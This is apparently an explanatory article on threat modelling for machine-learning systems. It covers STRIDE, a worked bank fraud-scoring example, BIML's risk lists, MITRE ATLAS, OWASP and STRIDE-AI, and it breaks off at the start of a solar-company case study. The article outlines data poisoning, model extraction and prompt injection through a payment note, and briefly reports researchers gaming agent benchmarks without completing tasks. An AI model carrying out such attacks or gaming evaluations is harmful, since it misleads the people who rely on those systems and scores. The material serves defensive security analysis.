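# Modelling ICT risk in AI systems: how threats are mapped to components, data flows and trust boundaries

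## How a system is drawn and searched for threats

Threat modelling means finding security problems in a computer system by studying its design. Analysts draw the system as a set of components with data moving between them, mark the places where trust changes, and ask at each point what an attacker could do. Firms use the answers to judge their information and communication technology (ICT) risk, the harm they could suffer through that technology. The method is older than the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but it has only recently been adapted to systems that contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes largely from the data it learnt from. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a selection of eight such adaptations, dating from 2020 to 2024.

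Much of the method took shape at Microsoft. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack, who ran the programme, traces the company's first written version to a 1999 internal document by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder. Early sessions relied on brainstorming, which may suit experts but gives little assurance that the list of threats is complete or that a second group would produce the same one. The replacement has four steps: draw the system, list the threats, decide what to do about each, and check the work. Microsoft meant it for ordinary engineers, and Shostack guesses that most of them had at most two hours of recent training in it. He concedes that the method lacks strong theoretical foundations and claims only that it is useful.

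### The drawing

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element. An outside party, which many textbooks call an "external entity", is a person, website or other system that the builders do not control. A process is running code. A data store is data at rest, such as a file or a database, and a data flow is a movement of data between two of the other elements. These are usually drawn as a rectangle, a circle, a pair of parallel lines and an arrow, respectively.

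Microsoft added the trust boundary to the diagram, a dotted line or box that separates different levels of privilege. Examples are the edge of a company's network and the line between an ordinary user's program and the part of the operating system that controls the machine. Shostack reports that a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, and that its size depends mostly on how many boundaries it has and how much detail the analyst needs about what crosses them.

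Microsoft chose this kind of drawing because engineers grasp it quickly and because many attacks travel with the data. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diagrams and Symbols in Threat Models* points out that an architecture chart made of a cloud provider's product icons can be accurate but awkward to analyse, because the search for threats depends on knowing which of the four kinds each element belongs to.

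Suppose a bank runs a service that scores card payments for fraud. A customer sends a payment request. The scoring process loads the current model from the model store, computes a score, and approves or refuses the payment. It also writes the payment to a transaction store. Every few weeks, a training process reads the stored transactions, fits a new model to them and saves it in the model store. The system has one outside party, two processes, two data stores and six data flows, with a single trust boundary between the customer and the bank.

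| From | To | What moves | Crosses the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Scoring | Payment requests and later disputes | Yes |
| Scoring | Customer | Approval or refusal | Yes |
| Scoring | Transactions | Each payment, marked honest unless the customer disputes it | No |
| Transactions | Training | Past payments with their marks | No |
| Training | Model store | The new model | No |
| Model store | Scoring | The current model | No |

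### Asset, threat, vulnerability, risk

The search depends on distinguishing assets, threats, vulnerabilities and risks. An asset is anything worth protecting. In the bank's system, the assets are the model, the customers' payment records and the bank's ability to refuse a fraudulent payment. A threat is a possible attack or failure that would harm an asset. For example, someone could copy the bank's model by studying its answers. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed, such as a scoring process that doesn't limit how many requests a person can send. The risk from a threat depends on how likely or easy the threat is and how much harm it would do.

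Practitioners use these words loosely. Shostack notes that "threat" can mean the attacker or the thing that might go wrong. The checklist below uses only the second sense. In machine learning, some people use "threat modelling" to cover threats to the model, and others use it to cover threats from the model, such as a language model that writes phishing emails. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, sketches the two separately for this reason. The fraud service involves only threats to the system.

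### STRIDE, element by element

The checklist is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, which Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* defines as follows. Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. Tampering is changing data without authorisation. Repudiation is denying an action one took. Information disclosure is seeing data without permission, denial of service is overwhelming the system, and elevation of privilege is having permissions one should not have.

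If an analyst asked all six questions of every element, some would turn up no threats. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of Microsoft reviewed records of security flaws and saw that the threats clustered by type of element. Their unpublished analysis led to a technique called STRIDE per element, in which analysts check each type of element only for the threats that tend to affect it.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
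|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | – | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data flow | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Someone can impersonate a customer, and a customer can deny having made a payment, but customers are not part of the system the bank designs. Repudiation also applies to a store of logs, because an attacker who deletes the log removes the evidence. Shostack says that the table concentrates on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and that another organisation might extend or replace it. For instance, the table omits information disclosure by an outside party, which would cover a fair part of what people mean by privacy.

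The fraud service has 38 candidate threats: 2 for the customer, 12 for the two processes, 6 for the two stores and 18 for the six flows. Only 6 of the 38 are on flows that cross the trust boundary. If the bank also relies on the transactions store as its record in disputes, that store counts as a log and the total is 39.

Most of the work is checking each candidate threat, and many turn out to matter little. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* takes a tiny diagram that yields at least 18 threats and remarks that most of them mean little. It hardly matters, for example, that one caller can pose as another if the component treats all callers alike. For information disclosure at the model store, the analyst asks whether someone without permission could read the file. If so, the usual remedies are access control or encryption, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front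 Lines* (2012) describes. More generally, Shostack lists four responses in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defence, invent a special one (with caution), or accept the risk.

### Weighing what the search finds

Accepting a risk requires a way to measure it, and measurement practice is less settled. A common approach scores likelihood and impact separately and multiplies them. Shostack was wary of such arithmetic. He complained that DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft had at one point added to its method, produced numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation.

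*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) offers one answer to that complaint. It drops likelihood altogether and asks whether an attack would be feasible for someone already in a position to try it. An assessor inspects configuration files, logs and similar records, and grades each of 62 security controls from 0 to 3 against a written standard. The framework combines those grades into a strength, also from 0 to 3, for each defence against a given attack. Defences that block the attack's main mechanism count as core and the others as optional. Feasibility then follows from fixed rules:

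- It is 3, the worst value, if any core defence has strength 0.
- Otherwise it is 2 if any core defence has strength 1 or any optional one has strength 0.
- Otherwise it is 1 if any core defence has strength 2 or any optional one has strength 1.
- It is 0 only if every core defence has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2.

An attacker might try to copy the fraud model by collecting its answers. The framework suggests access control and query rate limits as core defences against this, with monitoring as optional. If the bank's strengths are 3 for access control, 1 for rate limits and 2 for monitoring, feasibility is 2. Without rate limits it would be 3, however good the access control, and with rate limits at full strength it would be 0. Two assessors with the same records and the same standard should reach the same figure, which isn't true of most likelihood scores. But someone still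 has to decide which defences are core, and the system's owner has to judge impact separately. In the framework's own experiments every attack received an impact score of 2, because the harm from a successful attack can't be judged from public code repositories. The experiments therefore tested only the feasibility half of the method.

### A false transaction

The fraud service faces one serious threat that the search handles badly. A fraudster could open an account and make many small purchases of a kind they later mean to make with stolen cards, paying for all of them and disputing none. Each request crosses the trust boundary as ordinary input. The fraudster is using their own account, nobody alters the message, and the scoring process works as its builders intended. Each payment goes into the transactions store with the mark "honest". Weeks later the training process reads these payments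 along a flow that crosses no trust boundary, and the next model learns that purchases of this kind are safe.

The 38 candidate threats include tampering with the training process and tampering with the model store, and an analyst who already knows about this attack can classify it as either. Nothing on the list would suggest the attack to an analyst who doesn't know about it, because tampering means changing data without authorisation and this customer was authorised to take every step.

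When threat lists are long, analysts usually save time by concentrating on the flows that cross a trust boundary. Tools encourage this. Schematex, a program that draws these diagrams and runs the STRIDE table automatically, flags every such flow as a place where threats concentrate. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) goes further and assumes, in its model of a healthcare assistant, that flows within a boundary are secure. For conventional software, that is often a sensible way to save effort. In the fraud service, it would leave unexamined the flow from transactions to training, which is the one that causes the damage.

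Data that has passed a check is trustworthy only for some purposes. Shostack described this difficulty as an open research problem, though he was not writing about machine learning. The bank checked that the payment was valid, but not that it was suitable for training a model. One fix is to draw a second trust boundary between the transactions store and the training process. The analyst must then treat past payments as untrusted input and ask what checks them before they enter training.

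The best-known public example of a missing inspection is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from its conversations with Twitter users in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. A diagram on the Shostack + Friends Blog shows training data going straight from Twitter to Tay, with no data quality process in between. The post acknowledges that the diagram is probably wrong about how Tay learnt, since Microsoft did not retrain a whole model at every message, but it is right to highlight the missing data quality process.

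### The main attacks on AI

The fraudster attacked the bank by data poisoning, one of seven attacks that recur in threat models of AI systems. The table shows where each attack applies in the fraud service. "Parameters", or weights, are the numbers that make up the model and are set during training.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Where it enters | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Changes or adds data that a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | Flow from customer to scoring, then the transactions store | The next model in the model store |
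| Evasion | Shapes an input so that a finished model misjudges it | Flow from customer to scoring | The scoring process |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it queries and studying the answers | Both flows between customer and scoring | The secrecy of the model store |
| Weight theft | Takes the file of parameters from the systems that store or run the model | Model store, or the scoring process that loads it | The secrecy of the model store |
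| Model inversion | Works back from a model's answers or parameters to reconstruct features of its training data | Both flows between customer and scoring | The secrecy of the transactions store |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Both flows between customer and scoring | The secrecy of the transactions store |
| Prompt injection | Supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions in place of those of its user or operator | Any flow that carries text to a language model | The process that runs the model, and whatever it can reach |

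Poisoning and evasion can both get a bad payment approved, but poisoning changes the model beforehand, while evasion finds an input that the unchanged model gets wrong. Attackers also combine these techniques. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team (staff who test their own company's systems by attacking them) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. Without touching the code, they sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used those to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. On the bank's drawing, the whole attack would run along the two flows between customer and scoring.

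The fraud scorer reads numbers, so it cannot fall victim to prompt injection. If the bank added a language model to summarise suspicious payments for its staff, the free-text note on a payment could carry instructions to that model. The customer's data flow would then carry a new threat, even though its arrow on the diagram stayed the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports one definition of prompt injection, which covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under that definition, a legitimate user can cause a prompt injection by accident.

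In most rows of the table, the attack enters at one element and harms another, which is difficult to capture with a method that examines each element separately. For example, an analyst applying STRIDE to the transactions store would identify information disclosure as a threat, respond with access control and encryption, and may then consider the threat resolved. Neither control stops model inversion or membership inference, because the attacker never opens the store. Instead, the attacker uses answers that the bank intentionally sends out to extract information the model retained from the store.

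It also helps to ask what access the attacker has. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* distinguishes between someone in the supply chain, who can influence the software or models a firm takes from others; a user, who can only send requests; and an insider with authorised access to data, who can alter what the model learns from. In the fraud service, a customer can only send requests, but these become training data, so the customer has some of the insider's influence over what the model learns. The diagram leaves out the supply chain. If the bank started from a model that another company had trained, a complete diagram would need a second outside party and another flow across the boundary, which together would add five candidate threats.

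### Two catalogues of threats

Because STRIDE does not list these attacks, analysts usually use a list of known ones alongside the drawing. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one such list, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and contains the techniques for achieving it. CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release, of which 14 come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers everything from querying a public service to having the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target to practise on.

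ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release, and by May 2026 there were about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases and much new material on AI agents (models that take actions as well as produce text). The newest release that *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, cites is v2026.08, from August. Names also change. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, lists a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation where the May release had AI Attack Staging. An assessment that cites ATLAS without a release number is therefore hard to check a year later.

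MITRE's own description of the case studies, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), includes realistic demonstrations by red teams, such as the Microsoft exercise. CyberDefenders is therefore a little generous in describing the case studies as real attacks on real systems. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence behind it, and the grade "feasible" means someone has shown it to work in a research setting. An analyst who wants to know what criminals actually do should check the grade first.

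The other catalogue is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. (An LLM is a large language model.) The current edition is that of 2026, which came out at the start of August. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives the ranking:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
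3. Excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical indexes through which a model looks up documents)
10. Improper output handling

OWASP (2026) says it checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition. The two did not always match, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident count alone. OWASP attributes this to firms working hard to stop such attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach the public record. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts had overrated the danger, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion with some data behind it.

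The OWASP list is also narrower than ATLAS. It covers applications built on language models, so it has no obvious entry for evasion of a fraud scorer, and model extraction appears only under unbounded consumption, as one thing an attacker can do with unlimited queries. Nagaraja and Bahsi used STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list together for their healthcare assistant. Even with all three, the analyst has to decide which entries belong to which element of the drawing, so the drawing must show the parts of a machine-learning system in enough detail to match entries to them.

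## A generic machine-learning system in nine components

The drawing of the bank's fraud service shows everything that turns past payments into a new model as one circle marked "training". The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, has divided that process into parts. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) drew a generic machine-learning system as nine components and examined what could go wrong in each. Gary McGraw, who co-founded BIML in 2019, made his name in software security, where architectural risk analysis originated. The method looks for risks in a system's design rather than errors in its code, and BIML treats it as roughly equivalent to a threat model.

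Raw data from the world goes into dataset assembly, which converts it into a form that a learning algorithm can read. The resulting datasets have three parts. The training set goes to the learning algorithm. The validation set helps engineers tune the algorithm's settings and catch overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and fails on new ones. The test set goes to evaluation after learning ends. This process produces the model. When the system is in use, an inference algorithm applies the model to inputs to produce outputs.

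*Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, 2021) gives the number of risks that BIML found in each component. The table lists these numbers beside the parts of the fraud service.

| Component | Kind | In the fraud service | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Data | Customers' payments and disputes | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Process | Turning stored payments into rows of numbers | 8 |
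| 3. Datasets | Data | Those rows, split three ways | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Process | The program that fits the new model | 11 |
| 5. Evaluation | Process | Missing from the drawing | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Data | Each new payment request | 5 |
| 7. Model | Data | The file in the model store | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | Process | The scoring process | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Data | Approvals and refusals | 7 |
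| The system as a whole | – | – | 10 |

BIML counts 78 risks in total and calls the list the BIML-78, though the 2020 text describes 79 because two risks under the inference algorithm share a number. Of the risks, 28 fall under the first three components, which all concern data before training.

Filling in the third column already reveals that nothing in the diagram checks whether a new model works well before it is used to assess payments.

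### Harm without an attacker

Many of the 78 risks don't require an attacker. One of the raw-data risks is a feedback loop. BIML's example, which it treats partly as rumour, is that Google Translate once trained on web pages it had translated itself, so its mistakes became examples of correct translation. The fraud service has a similar loop. When the model refuses a fraudulent payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute, so the payment enters the transactions store marked "honest". The better the current model is at stopping some kind of fraud, the more examples of that fraud are marked "honest" in the next model's training data.

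Cleaning data during dataset assembly can remove information that matters. If engineers convert Spanish text to an older character set that has no accents, "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato), and no later component can recover the difference. The risk in the datasets is a bad split between training and test data. If a model trains on six categories but its test set contains only two of them, a good test score doesn't measure how well the model handles the other four.

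The choice of learning algorithm can itself leave data exposed. For example, k-nearest neighbours classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples, so a hospital that used it would have to keep patients' records on the servers that answer outside requests. The leading risk in the evaluation component is overfitting. This is an ordinary engineering failure, but it also helps attackers, because an overfitted model may produce the wrong output for an input that differs only slightly from a training example.

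Other risks do involve an attacker. Many inference algorithms return a confidence score with each answer. If the fraud service did so, a fraudster could alter a payment a little at a time and see which changes lowered the score. But without the score, honest users couldn't tell a firm judgement from a guess. An attacker could also intercept the model's outputs and change "refuse" to "approve" before they reach the recipient. McGraw and colleagues point out that people often can't explain a model's answers anyway, so a false one may go unnoticed.

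The ten system-wide risks arise between components or from how people use the whole system. For example, if a bank's fraud model raises too many false alarms, staff learn to ignore its alarms, including real ones. This can happen even if each component works to its specification.

BIML defines security very broadly, which helps a firm assess its ICT risk because the firm has to count failures as well as attacks. McGraw (2023), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, says that BIML avoids the usual academic label, "adversarial machine learning", because it implies an attacker doing something difficult, and some security risks don't require one. The 2020 analysis goes further, arguing that no unreliable and fragile system can be secure. BIML's risks even include researchers describing their results too sloppily for others to repeat them, which most security teams would regard as outside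 their job.

### From the design back to the attacks

BIML starts from the design because of what happened in software security in the 1990s. Security specialists found flaws in finished software one at a time, and vendors fixed them one at a time, a routine known in the field as "penetrate and patch". It never ended, because nobody was changing how engineers designed software. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues saw machine learning heading the same way, with many striking attacks reported in the press and little work on the designs that allowed them.

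They also doubt what a test can prove. McGraw told Rik Farrow in a 2024 interview that "you cannot pen test your way to security". A pen test (penetration test) is an attempt to break into one's own system. If a tester tries every published attack and all of them fail, a new attack may still succeed. This is right, but the design approach has the opposite weakness. It lists things that might go wrong without evidence of how often they do, and BIML gives no scores for likelihood or harm.

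BIML then considers known attacks, treating an attack as a coordinated use of several risks. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker changes the system's behaviour or takes information from it, and by whether the target is the data, the inputs or the model.

| Target | Attacker changes behaviour | Attacker takes information |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning | Model inversion, membership inference |
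| Inputs | Evasion | Input extraction |
| Model | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt | Model extraction |

In its diagram, BIML marks the attacks in the middle column where the attacker interferes, and those in the right-hand column as information flowing out of the system. Input extraction applies when outputs are public but inputs are secret. For instance, someone who knows the dose a medical model recommended might infer facts in the patient's record.

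Two of the seven attacks in the fraud service's table, weight theft and prompt injection, are missing here. BIML left out weight theft because it mostly set aside attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, and prompt injection was not yet a recognised attack in 2020. However, one of the system-wide risks, mixing data with commands, is close to prompt injection.

BIML divides its diagram into three attack surfaces, or areas where an attacker can get at the system: deployment, engineering and data sources. These are the nearest equivalent to trust boundaries, which BIML does not draw. Deployment is the easiest to reach, since anyone can study a public service at length. Data sources are the furthest from the system's behaviour, but an attacker may find them particularly easy to alter unnoticed.

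### The top ten, and why data matter most

From the long list, McGraw and colleagues chose ten risks as the most important:

1. Adversarial examples (the altered inputs that an attacker uses for evasion)
2. Data poisoning
3. Online system manipulation (steering a model that goes on learning while in use)
4. Transfer learning attack (a flaw or trap in a ready-made model that others build on)
5. Data confidentiality (secrets from the training data that someone can draw out of the model)
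6. Data trustworthiness (sources that are unsuitable, unreliable or open to tampering)
7. Reproducibility (results that nobody can repeat, so that errors go unnoticed)
8. Overfitting
9. Encoding integrity (distortions from the way engineers convert and filter data)
10. Output integrity (someone changing the answers on their way out)

The order is a little odd because adversarial examples come first, although BIML complains that they get so much attention that people forget everything else. In its discussion of raw data, BIML also says it will "go out on a limb" and call data the most important aspect of securing a machine-learning system.

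The main argument for this is that training data determine what a model does, much as code determines what an ordinary program does. To change a conventional program's behaviour, an attacker must change its code, which the firm guards, but changing a model's behaviour may only require altering some of its training examples, which often come from outside the firm. Where the source is public, the firm can't control who writes to it. A model trained on confidential records also carries traces of them wherever it is used. BIML thinks the learning algorithm presents far less risk than the data do.

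The argument is good, but BIML's very broad definition of data makes it easier to defend. Its "raw data" includes the inputs to a finished model and even the model's parameters, so adversarial examples also count as a data problem, and little is left to compare data with. The narrower claim, that firms should worry more about training data than about the training algorithm, is the useful one. BIML makes it practical by asking what fraction of the training data an attacker could control, and to what extent. Researchers have since tried to estimate this in experiments on training sets collected from the web.

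### A library of risks

Shostack reviewed the analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but listed ways it would be hard to use. Some risks overlap, and he could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. The list also mixes attacks, failures and the results of failures, such as legal trouble. He noted that BIML had analysed the components but not the data flows between them, though he admitted that adding the flows would make the list even more repetitive.

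His larger doubt was about how to use the BIML-78. A group can work through STRIDE as a prompt in a meeting, but the BIML-78 seemed to him more like a library. He concluded that BIML had produced an analysis rather than an analytic tool, though someone could build a tool around its core.

BIML does not seem to have answered Shostack point by point, but its documents address much of what he raised. The mixture of attacks and failures is deliberate, for the reasons above. BIML admits that the list is "somewhat dauntingly large" and says it wrote the list mostly to organise its own thinking. It intends the list as a baseline for engineers to consult while analysing a particular system. Shostack took the ten system-wide risks to be additional to the 78, but McGraw's slides include them in the 78.

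An ordinary data flow diagram would show a payment request and the bank's reply as arrows. BIML treats inputs and outputs as components, so it does examine those two flows, and the complaint about data flows is only half right. In practice, BIML's greater weakness is that, beyond its top ten, it offers no procedure for deciding which of its 78 entries to take up first. Shostack's suggestion that someone should test the list on its intended readers still seems sensible. Other methods, such as STRIDE-AI, start from each asset and what it must guarantee, which gives the analyst a shorter list of questions.

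### Does the generic list fit a specific system?

BIML says that risks in its generic system "will almost certainly apply in any specific ML system". Its 2020 example does little to test this claim, because it only matches the nine components to the system behind Google Translate, with Wikipedia and news articles among the raw data and sentence pairs as the datasets. BIML describes the remaining work as straightforward but does not carry it out.

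The fraud service is a better test of the list, which does well at first. Applying STRIDE did not reveal the attack in which a fraudster poisons the training data with honest purchases. Asking BIML's question about what fraction of the training data an attacker controls does reveal it, because any customer controls the records of their own payments and nothing limits how many payments they make.

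Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Two of the risks concern cameras and other sensors, which the bank doesn't use. Another four concern models trained by someone else, but the bank trains its own. Others apply to "online" systems, which learn continuously, rather than "offline" ones, which engineers train once and freeze. The fraud service is between the two, because its model is frozen for a few weeks and then replaced by one that has learnt from customers' behaviour in the meantime. An analyst who classed it as "offline" would rule out the risk of attackers slowly retraining the system through its inputs, which is the method the fraudster uses.

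The nine components transfer well to specific systems, and the individual risks transfer often enough to be worth checking. A specific system can also have risks that the generic list lacks, and such risks mattered a good deal in the kind of system BIML analysed next.

### When someone else trained the model

In January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published an architectural risk analysis of large language models. According to *BIML Results*, one purpose was to show that engineers could adapt the BIML-78 to a particular kind of system. The new list has 81 risks.

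The total hardly changed, but some control over the risks moved to the model's vendor. Training a large language model costs so much that most firms rent or download one. In Fisher's *Q&A*, McGraw says that when BIML redrew its nine components for this case, "four of the components just got put in a black box". From his description, these are dataset assembly, datasets, evaluation and presumably the learning algorithm. The vendor chose the training data, decided how to divide it and judged when the model was good enough. The buyer can't see these decisions but bears their consequences.

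BIML assigns 23 of the 81 risks to the black box. Ordinary access controls don't help with them, because the harm is already in the model when the firm receives it. Further training on the firm's own data doesn't help either. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* reports McGraw's view that such training only hides the original risks more deeply. He says the same of models that anyone can download. A firm that has the weights file can inspect component 7, but it learns little from it about components 1 to 5.

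The feedback loop also moved up the ranking, from outside the top ten in 2020, when it was one of 13 raw-data risks, to first place in 2024, under the name "recursive pollution". It arises when a language model produces a confident error, someone posts it online, and a vendor collects it as training data for the next model. McGraw told Fisher that the process also erodes rare information. Each round of training favours what is common in the data, so the unusual cases that experts argue about gradually disappear. Another leading risk, "data debt", is the bad data in training sets too large for anyone to check.

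Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* quotes McGraw's warning that the pollution could soon be beyond control. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the pollution has not done the general damage he feared. However, a loss of rare knowledge would be harder to notice than a loss of overall ability.

Since buyers can't manage the 23 risks themselves, BIML wants governments to regulate the vendors. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes BIML's view that controlling how people use these models, without controlling their design, is "folly". For each black-box risk, BIML's analysis suggests what a regulator could ask. McGraw compares the resulting disclosures to the list of ingredients on a can of food. He concedes to Farrow that such a list would not explain how a model reaches its answers, but a buyer would at least learn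 what went into it.

A firm that draws its own system should therefore show the vendor as an outside party and treat the model as untrusted input, although the diagram can't show what the model contains.

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a later report from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), concludes that a buyer cannot measure a model's security from outside. Benchmarks, the standard tests vendors use to compare models, can leak into training data once they are public, and a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure itself. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any tasks. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the BIML report in *On AI Security* (2026).

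BIML's proposed alternative to a score is cleaner training data and standards for how firms build their systems, like those software companies adopted over the past 30 years. These standards record what a firm does to make a system secure, but BIML accepts that they don't measure how secure the system is.

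## STRIDE-AI: threats derived from what each asset must guarantee

STRIDE-AI gives the analyst a starting point, which the Berryville Institute's long list of risks does not. The analyst lists the assets of a machine-learning project, asks how each could fail, names the security property that the failure would break, and looks up the matching STRIDE threat in a table. Mauri and Damiani wrote *STRIDE-AI* (2021) for security staff who find themselves responsible for a machine-learning system, and concentrated on data. Their *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) extended the method to models and design artefacts and added a fuller procedure for finding failures.

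### From an asset to its failures

The analyst follows the machine-learning life cycle from requirements through data management, learning, tuning and deployment to maintenance, when engineers monitor the model and retrain it if needed. Each stage uses or produces assets, which Mauri and Damiani group into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as the system's architecture and data formats). They identify possible failures for 18 assets: eight kinds of data, six model assets and four artefacts.

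To find the failures, the analyst uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in the military and spread to aerospace, cars and other industries. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, and an effect is the harm that follows. The procedure has four steps:

1. The asset's owner lists its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The managers of the work note what each function needs from other assets.
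3. They identify defects that could impair a function, with causes and effects.
4. Security analysts match these failures to threats.

The questions that accompany these steps are the most useful part. The team asks how the asset could fail to do its job, how it could do something unintended, how someone could misuse it, and what has gone wrong with it before. Most of these questions don't assume an attacker, so the team considers accidents as well as attacks, as the Berryville analysis does.

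Validation data shows what the questions can reveal. Engineers often stop training when a model's error on the validation data rises, because this suggests overfitting. Mauri and Damiani point out that altering a single validation item may be enough to cause a false rise and end training too early. An analyst who asked only whether someone could change the file would not learn why such a small change matters.

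### From a failure to a threat

Each failure should break one of six security properties, and each property corresponds to one letter of STRIDE. Mauri and Damiani adapted the definitions below to machine learning.

| Property | Meaning for machine learning | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | One can verify that an output came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its life cycle | Tampering |
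| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Running the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model answers inputs with useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

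*Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* gives the same six pairs for ordinary STRIDE, so the contribution here is the definitions in the middle column. They are a little awkward to use because only integrity covers information in general, while the other five describe a running model. A training set can't be authentic in the sense that the model generated it, so in practice Mauri and Damiani use the ordinary meaning, that data come from the source they appear to come from.

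STRIDE-AI defines confidentiality more exactly for training data. Let *f* be a labelled training set, *F* the model trained on it, and *F′* a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random entry *r* replaces one entry *e*. The training set is confidential if someone can infer no more about *e* from observing *F* in use than from observing *F′*. A nearest-neighbour model's training set is not confidential, because the model contains it.

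This standard is very demanding if read strictly, since most models change at least slightly with each record they learn from. Differential privacy, the mathematical theory that Mauri and Damiani cite here, sets a numerical limit on the acceptable difference. STRIDE-AI sets no such limit, so its definition covers what a leak is but not how large a leak the analyst should tolerate.

The next table shows which properties Mauri and Damiani attach to each of the 18 assets. The threats are in brackets in the headings.

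| Asset | Authenticity (spoofing) | Integrity (tampering) | Non-repudiation (repudiation) | Confidentiality (disclosure) | Availability (denial of service) | Authorisation (elevation of privilege) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Raw data | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-processed data | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Labelled data | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
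| Augmented data | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Validation data | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Held-out test cases | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Inferences (the model's outputs) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-processing algorithms | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Hyper-parameters (training settings) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning algorithms | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
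| Model parameters | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained models | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Deployed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model architecture | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Hardware design | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Data and metadata formats | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Learned data indexes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |

This leaves 44 pairs of asset and threat to examine out of a possible 108. Some of the gaps are hard to defend. Raw data has no entry for tampering, although Mauri and Damiani list stealthy modification of raw data among the known attacks on it. Labelled data has no entry for disclosure, although their precise definition of confidentiality is about a labelled training set.

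### A solar company's failure predictor

The case study concerns Light Source, a large European renewable energy company. It wanted to predict hardware failures at its power stations, avoid power cuts, and manage the flow of power with less waste. The models ran on the platform of TOREADOR, an EU-funded research project in which the company was a partner.

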